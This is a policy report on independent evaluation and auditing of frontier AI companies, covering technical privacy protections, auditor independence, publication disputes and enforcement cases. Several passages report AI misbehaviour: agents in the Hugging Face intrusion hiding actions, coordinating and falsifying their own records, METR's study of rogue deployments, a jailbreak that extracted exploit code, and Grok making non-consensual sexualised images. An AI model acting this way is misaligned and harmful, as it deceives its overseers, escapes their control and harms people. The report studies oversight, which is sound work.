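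The protection holds as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not conspire. Google owned the model and ran the cloud in these trials, so the evaluators had to trust the company they were testing more than the general scheme requires. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues describe signatures that trace back to the chip maker and that each participant can check independently. Running the next trial on another company's cloud would remove most of the doubt.

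The enclave probably slows the computer by less than 5%, according to earlier measurements cited by Trask and colleagues. MINT Research says the main expense is legal agreements and code review. The model fitted on one chip, but the largest models will need clusters of chips. Google and its partners also published no score for Gemini, so the public learned from the trials that the secrecy worked, but nothing about the model's safety. Because both sides approve the code in advance, an enclave suits a fixed set of questions much better than an open-ended investigation.

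Deeper tests inside enclaves are at an earlier stage. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, describes a design by the think tank Pour Demain that would let an auditor record and alter a model's activations while software controls what leaves the enclave. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* lists questions researchers still have to settle, including how far enclaves can scale and whether they might fail unnoticed.

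### Zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. A company could publish a hash of its weights and attach to each answer a proof that the weights with that hash produced it. The assessor could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. Generating the proofs takes a lot of computing power because each one has to cover the enormous number of calculations behind an answer. The method still seems to be at the research stage for large models. It was one of the topics at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed ways of checking AI systems without unrestricted access.

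Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset. The company adds random noise to each statistic it publishes, so that the result would be nearly as likely if any one person's data were missing. In a common version, the amount of noise is:

noise scale = the most that one person can change the result ÷ ε

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with a smaller ε giving more privacy. Suppose that 15 of 10,000 users in a region show signs of suicidal planning. One person can change that count by at most 1, so with ε = 0.5 the noise scale is 2. About 95% of the time, the company would publish a figure within 6 of the true count, between 9 and 21. Adding or removing one user would change the probability of any particular result by a factor of at most 1.65 (e^0.5).

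An error of 6 hardly matters when the true count is 1,500 out of a million users. But each further question about the same people weakens their protection. To answer 20 questions with the same total ε, the company could use only 0.025 for each, which would raise the usual error to about 120. A count of 1,500 would still be useful, but a count of 15 would be far smaller than the error. Differential privacy therefore works well for common behaviour in large groups and badly for rare harms in small ones.

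For chatbot records this is mostly still a proposal, such as Strauss and colleagues' plan for noisy event logs.

### When protections reveal the test

Logs that help a company notice a stolen account also let it read testers' questions, which could end up in the next model's training data, on purpose or by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, this risk helps explain why outsiders tested OpenAI's o3 on the "semi-private" questions of the ARC-AGI reasoning test and held back the fully private ones.

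Companies have usually dealt with this by promising not to keep logs, which the assessor has to take on trust. The European Commission can order a developer to switch logging off, but other assessors have no such power. One compromise is to split the log. The company would see which account was active, when, and how much data left its servers, and an independent custodian would hold the text of the prompts. The weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes, so the company could spot someone copying them without reading any prompts. Someone training an imitation on the answers would be harder to notice, because that can look like a large test. If the company couldn't tell which it was, it could ask the custodian to check. This would slow the response to a real attack, so the custodian would need someone on duty at all hours.

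Registering research plans with the company in advance has the same weakness, because a company that knows the plan can prepare for the test. Longpre and colleagues suggested such registration so that the company could tell a tester from an attacker before banning anyone. Researchers could instead lodge their plans with the independent body, which would open a plan only if the company suspended the researcher's account. A tester might then lose access for a day or two while the body checked the plan, but the company would not know about the test beforehand.

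## Appointing assessors and keeping them independent

A company uses security checks to decide whether it can trust an assessor, but the public's reasons to trust that assessor depend mostly on the assessor's contract with the company: who chose the assessor, who pays, which questions are in scope, which employees the assessor may talk to, and who controls what the assessor publishes. AI companies gave outsiders much deeper access in 2026 than in earlier years, but they still chose the assessors and set most of these terms.

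### Who can do the work

Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are publicly funded, so they don't need money from the companies they assess. They can also use secret information about weapons and cyberattacks. But without legal powers, they depend on companies' cooperation. A government that wants its AI industry to grow may also be reluctant to embarrass a leading company.

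The best-known non-profit assessor is METR, which takes no fees from companies for its assessments. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. Commercial firms could probably expand faster, since accountants and consultants already have large staffs, but they usually hope to sell more work to the same client. Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator.

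An embedded evaluator works inside the company, often on its computers, and can come across things that nobody would have put in a document for outsiders. But people who spend months working alongside a company's staff may find it harder to criticise them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a lead auditor take responsibility for each audit and hire specialists in fields such as biology or computer security. Lead auditors should not own shares in the company they audit. This rules out many of the best-qualified people, because AI experts often hold such shares. The paper suggests that recent employees could still do narrow technical work under somebody else's lead. Its own contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which assess AI companies. These contributors know the work well, but their organisations would benefit if companies had to buy more assessments.

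### What an audit can conclude

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. They do not measure how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. They are also separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which cover only what a tester receives.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Main evidence | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss |
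|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | API access to several versions, company statements, a few interviews | Three weeks of tests found no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, internal records, interviews across the company | The auditors reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
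| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

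Suppose a company says it tests every model before release to see whether it could help someone make biological weapons. At AAL-1, the auditors read the policy, question a few people and test one system. At AAL-2, they pick a past release, check the dated records of the decision and rerun some of the tests. At AAL-3, they watch the next decision as the company makes it. At AAL-4, they also look for models the company never mentioned.

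The paper recommends AAL-1 now as the minimum for frontier AI, which it defines as systems no more than a year behind the best. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Published in January 2026, it projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 with heavy investment in the necessary tools. Even an AAL-2 audit mostly catches carelessness, because the auditor assumes that the company is not actively lying.

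The levels combine several conditions that do not always occur together. AAL-3, for example, requires that the auditor's funding come from outside the audited company. METR already meets that condition in work that otherwise looks like AAL-1. An audit report should therefore state the access, time and funding source separately, as well as the level.

The cost estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that money is not the main obstacle. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a developer at the $500 million threshold in the American state laws. A harder problem is how to pay the auditor without giving the company influence over the result.

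### When the audited company pays

A company usually pays the firm that audits its accounts. An auditor who finds something wrong may lose the client and other business too. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors.

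*Frontier AI Auditing* borrows much of this system. It proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation, public registers of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. It also says an auditor's fee must not depend on the result. That rule is necessary but weak, because an auditor who is paid the same whatever the result may still expect to lose the client after an unfavorable one.

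Another common safeguard limits the share of an auditor's fees that may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. This is hard to apply in a field with so few customers. If all its clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to stay below 15% and 11 to stay below 10%. The paper accepts that the limit for AI may have to be higher. Auditors could also take on smaller AI companies to stay within the limit.

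In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a more thorough change through a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other teams recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

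The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. It is also easier to measure smoke twice than to recheck a judgement about whether a model might deceive its developer. But the design would suit AI quite well. A regulator could charge developers a levy, assign each developer an accredited auditor and pay a second team to repeat part of the work. New York already funds its supervisory office through a levy on developers, so a levy for audits would not be a big step.

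### How a weak audit can do harm

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that writing audit standards for AI can be harmful, because the field changes too quickly for fixed rules and the result may be a growing collection of inconsistent standards that nobody follows. The paper proposes a permanent board to develop audit methods and keep revising them.

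A weak audit can mislead people even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose that 10% of developers have a serious flaw, and that an audit finds it 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. About 7% of the developers that pass still have the flaw (0.07 ÷ 0.97). A pass therefore lowers the chance of a flaw only slightly, but a hospital that sees the developer's certificate may stop asking questions.

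A company is more likely to pass an audit despite a flaw if it can choose its auditor. Suppose each of five auditors independently has a 20% chance of missing the flaw. If a regulator assigns one of them, the company has a 20% chance of passing. If the company can privately try all five and publish only the best result, its chance rises to 67% (1 − 0.8^5). Competing standards create a similar problem, because the company can look for one it already meets.

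The main counterargument is that auditors and companies learn by doing, and that a cautious AAL-1 report that states its limits is more informative than the company's own assurances. That seems right if readers pay attention to the limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns against audits that only tick boxes, and its proposed oversight body resembles the board that Manheim and colleagues want. But it proposes starting basic audits before such a body exists. In that case, the early audits should at least be public from the start, so that companies cannot hide any they abandon.

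### What METR could and could not say

An assessor that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access and information, as METR did for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and much private information about how the companies used and monitored AI agents. METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

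METR did not need the companies' approval to publish its report, and called this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. METR also let companies redact their own information, and mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR was unusually open about all this, explaining that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this had affected its decisions.

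The investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face was narrower and deeper. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to study how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists seven questions the two sides agreed on, including one added at OpenAI's request. They covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour.

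The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well the company had investigated, whether its planned fixes were adequate and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could explain what the agents had done, and they found that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records. They could not judge the company, though many readers would have wanted an independent investigation to do so.

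OpenAI first planned a two-day visit to review about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice, and they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all. To check how complete the larger set was, they took 100 random messages between agents and looked for the transcript behind each. They estimated that the agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check takes little work, and any assessor working from records the company selected should do something similar. A contract should also let the assessor ask for more time and data after seeing the first batch.

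METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI. The investigators spent them on GPT-5.6 Sol, which read most of the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR could not rule out that the model had misled its investigators, although they noticed no specific lies. Using another company's model would have removed this particular conflict, but OpenAI would then have had to let a competitor's system read its transcripts.

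METR's review of a risk report from Anthropic, published on 20 October, shows why a simple pass or fail would lose useful information. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, the risk may stop being low as soon as the models improve.

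METR (2026) set a good example with an earlier review. When Anthropic planned to revise its February risk report in response to criticism, METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what the company had changed.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that they should have "editorial independence". But in October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish and were still asking for strict control on 5 October. One of the two said that Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have softened by 8 October.

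Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

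The companies' main fear is that evaluators who work inside one developer will take its secrets to another. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would be a serious constraint in such a small field. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not run another study of four companies at once.

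Cases are harder when the information a company wants to keep secret is also the evidence for an assessor's findings. In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was doing more of the research. Anthropic had given METR unreleased test scores and interviews with researchers, but then redacted much of the explanation. METR wrote, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced its view of the risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to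 speed up too.

That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but not from everyone. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that boards and, in some cases, regulators should receive the full report. A regulator could then judge whether a redaction hid sensitive technical details or something embarrassing, since the company has an interest in blurring the difference.

Publication terms varied a great deal during 2026, even at the same company:

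- In June OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve a post about METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR (2026).
- In July and August METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its system for monitoring agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.
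- In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could say whether something important was missing.
- In October Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's publications and limited redactions to narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI had also taken part in the Frontier Risk Report, which it had no right to approve, before it insisted on approving the June post. The sensitivity of the information alone doesn't easily explain these differences, which suggest that the terms depended heavily on who negotiated each contract.

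In September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. Trump called it "morally binding", but according to Reuters it does not specify how the evaluations should work. The same month, evaluators published their minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The letter is much more specific than the accord, but no company has to follow it.

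### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessment teams (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). Anthropic staff can talk to them much as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

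Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do limited reviews and need the company's approval before they publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. Only METR is in the top tier. The system gives evaluators a way to earn trust, but it also gives new ones a reason to avoid offending the company that decides whether to promote them.

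Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, while six people with an employee's access have a great many documents to read. A government also appoints bank examiners, and the bank cannot dismiss them.

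OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four assessors, each with its own subject:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. A broader assessment of monitoring depends on further agreement.
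- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

OpenAI said that assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is a lot of access by the standards of a year earlier, though less than an employee has. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of them would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR's project is narrower than the one it had proposed. OpenAI reportedly considered buying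 Goodfire, one of the assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned it down, but that history is awkward for an independent assessor.

The limits on talking to staff may matter most. Nobody outside OpenAI can read its internal messages, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had skipped a test, and no document showed it, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal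 and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, which is a useful protection.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI responded to such criticism by saying that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

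Employees have to feel safe talking to assessors, whatever the contract says. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's September promise an "overpromise" that the company now wanted to "quietly walk back". Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

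| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | October review of Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Best internal models with raw reasoning; private information from four companies | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers; no queries to the main model | Anthropic's risk report and some evidence withheld from the public | Selected models, data and approved staff; no internal messages |
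| Time | Four-week assessment window | Six days on site over three visits | Review published in October of a report from August | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce |
| Scope | Could internal agents start a rogue deployment? | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour | One section, on misalignment in high-stakes settings | One subject for each assessor |
| Payment | No fee, under METR's standard policy | No fee; about $400,000 in API credits | No fee, under METR's standard policy | No fee for METR under its policy; the others' fees not reported |
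| Redaction | Companies could redact their own information or leave silently | OpenAI could redact anything not public; METR could say if it mattered | The public version leaves out some examples | OpenAI may redact confidential information; Apollo may explain the effect |

### Voluntary tests and legal duties

The US and UK institutes have found problems through voluntary testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, with early access to ChatGPT Agent, found two new security vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker impersonate users on other websites. But because testing is voluntary, a company can withhold any model. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute had tested earlier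 Anthropic models, and the decision reportedly caused concern in the British government, which had no power to require the test.

| Arrangement | What it provides | Binding? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK institutes | Tests agreed with each company | No | Under way; Anthropic withheld one model from the UK |
| White House accord | Independent evaluation, with no details | Only "morally" | Signed in September 2026 |
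| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers | Yes | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Evaluations by the Commission or experts it appoints | Yes | Power in force since August 2026; no public use so far |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal rules for frontier developers | Not yet | A proposal |

The annual audits that Illinois will require suit some subjects better than others. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends yearly or half-yearly checks for things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. It also recommends a new review after each major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the deployed system in between. A company that passed an Illinois audit in January could release several new models before its next audit. The audit report should therefore list the models and procedures it covers and the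 changes that would make it out of date.

The EU has the clearest test of independence. Outside experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act must meet the conditions in Article 68: relevant expertise, independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The word "any" covers the company's competitors as well as the company itself. A strict reading could also exclude a professor with a research grant from an AI company, or an organisation that relies on free API credits. The Commission would then have very few qualified people to choose from. It would be more practical to exclude people with jobs at AI companies, shares in them or large grants from them, and to require everyone to disclose smaller ties.

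Under this system the company neither picks the assessor nor controls access, which makes it stronger in principle than any of the voluntary arrangements. But until the Commission uses it, nobody will know whether the Commission can find enough independent experts or how much of their work it will publish.

The proposed US FRONTIER Act would set federal rules. Anthropic drafted a variation on it, which leaked. thezvi judged the draft stronger than the Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. If Congress overrode state audit requirements before 2028, Illinois's audits might never begin.

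## Turning findings into changes to the system

METR can tell Anthropic or OpenAI that a safeguard is flawed, but it can't make either company fix it. Two cases from 2026 show what can lead to a fix: a US order that took two Anthropic models off the market, and the scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

### From a finding to a repair

Suppose an assessor finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 3% of test conversations with distressed users. A workable procedure, with illustrative deadlines, would have six steps:

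1. **Notice.** The assessor sends the company the version tested, the number of attempts, the failures and most of the scripts, but holds some scripts back. A named person at the company confirms receipt.
2. **Deadline.** The more serious the fault, the sooner the company has to act. It might get a week to add a temporary filter and 90 days to retrain the model.
3. **Fix.** The company chooses the remedy, because it knows the system best, and records it in its change log.
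4. **Repeat test.** The assessor tests the public product again, including with the scripts it held back. It also counts how many harmless requests the new version refuses.
5. **Publication.** The assessor publishes both results and a description of the fix, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
6. **Escalation.** If the failure rate is still too high at the deadline, the case goes to an authority that can order a change.

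Setting the deadline requires some agreement on what counts as serious. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a jailbreak severity scale that the company is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. A scale for bad medical advice would need other criteria, such as how badly the advice could hurt someone and how many users receive it.

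### The legal levers

Without the sixth step, the other five depend on the company's goodwill. European law now offers several ways to press the company, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Lever | When an authority can use it | Effect on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | The developer of a model with systemic risk offers them during talks with the AI Office | The Commission can make them binding |
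| Risk mitigation under the Digital Services Act | The service is a very large platform or search engine | The company must reduce the risks it identifies, and chooses how |
| Corrective measures, AI Act Article 93 | The developer has not met its duties, or an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk | The Commission says what the developer must do |
| Interim measures, Article 5(3) of the 2026 regulation | Urgent risk of serious damage, and an apparent breach of the Act | Can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin |
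| Fines | After preliminary findings and a chance to reply | None directly |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall, Article 93 | "Where necessary and appropriate" | The model leaves the market in whole or in part |

Companies can make commitments quickly, but they may promise the wrong thing. X, which hosts Grok, agreed with the British regulator Ofcom to review reports of hate and terrorist content faster. In October, Ofcom (2026) published an update on X's first quarterly report. X had met its speed targets, but Ofcom was still concerned about how it handled the content, according to The News' *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*.

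Under the Digital Services Act, the company assesses its own risks first, so it can leave out the part of the service that causes them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three published annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". OpenAI's coming risk assessments of ChatGPT could have similar gaps.

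The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* allows the Commission to "request" measures from a developer, and the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. But it can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92, and no such evaluation has become public.

The Commission can use interim measures without an evaluation, but only if it makes a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the developer has broken the Act. It might therefore struggle to use them against a dangerous model whose developer had met all its duties.

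Fines take longer. The European Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years. The same regulation lets the Commission reopen a closed case if the measures it requested prove ineffective or the developer breaks a binding commitment. Repeat tests would supply the evidence for reopening a case, so the Commission should arrange them before the case is closed.

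### The export-control order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The company gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers found that they could get past Fable's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability.

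The US government learned of their report. Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not give specific details of the government's concern.

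Anthropic then trained a new filter and reported that it stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government's CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos on 26 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July.

The order led to a fix and a government test within three weeks, which is very fast, but the fix may not have made anyone much safer. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but if the finding is correct, anyone who wanted the code could have got it from a model that stayed on sale.

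The larger problem is that no published standard set out when the government would remove a model or what would bring it back. The conditions came only at the end, when Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* that the Commerce Department kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. A dispute about one jailbreak therefore gave the government influence over future models.

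Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" and objected to the use of export law for something it was not designed to do. It added that the government was already in conflict with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether the motive was safety or hostility. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for such models in August but did not publish it.

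Anthropic wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but did not argue against governments having this power. At a minimum, an emergency order should state the finding behind it, the test a fix must pass and the date when officials will review the order.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so researchers could count them, which they could not have done with a private chatbot. AI Forensics, a European research group, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% appeared to be 18 or younger, as estimated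 by Google's Gemini model, though estimating age from a picture is unreliable. Vergnolle cites a campaign group's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

Authorities acted within days. Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January demanding an answer by 9 January, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, as Newsbeast's *Ξεκινά επίσημη έρευνα για τις εικόνες σεξουαλικού χαρακτήρα που αναρτήθηκαν στο X* reported. The Commission opened its own investigation later that month.

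xAI made two changes. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app still let anyone make pictures, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January it announced that it had blocked the Grok account on X from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers too (Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026)). The first change came on the day of Ofcom's deadline and the second came two days after the formal investigation began. That suggests that the regulator's pressure mattered, but xAI was facing public outrage in many countries at the same time.

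The fix worked only in part. *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that nine Reuters reporters tested Grok after the second change. Grok's public account no longer produced as many sexualized images, but the chatbot still made them, even when the reporters said that the person in the photo had not consented. It complied with 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in a later one, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused comparable requests, so a stronger safeguard was possible.

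The remaining images were also harder for outsiders to count, because the chatbot made them in private. A regulator looking only at public posts would have concluded that the problem was mostly solved.

The legal cases have moved much more slowly. In October Ofcom said it had reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law. It had also found that some users could see pornography on X without verifying their age, and X changed its systems in response. That is a clearer example of a regulator's finding leading to a fix than the January changes. The Commission's case was still open in early December, more than ten months after it began. An EU ban on AI systems that make such images took effect on 2 December, though Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule more than enforcement of the old one.

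### How to tell whether a fix worked

Grok's compliance rate fell from 82% to 67% between Reuters' two rounds. With so few prompts, a difference at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Detecting a change in a less common fault requires a much bigger test.

Suppose the company with the 3% rate of dangerous advice says that its fix has reduced it to 2%. The number of test conversations needed to check this is:

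conversations per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the old failure rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a fix that does nothing would appear to change the rate one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real improvement of this size four times in five. The calculation gives 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 conversations with the old version and 3,800 with the new one.

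With only 1,000 conversations per version, the test would miss the improvement about 70% of the time. The assessor might then accuse the company of failing to fix a fault that it had reduced by a third. But marking 7,600 conversations would take five clinicians nearly six weeks if each read 53 a day.

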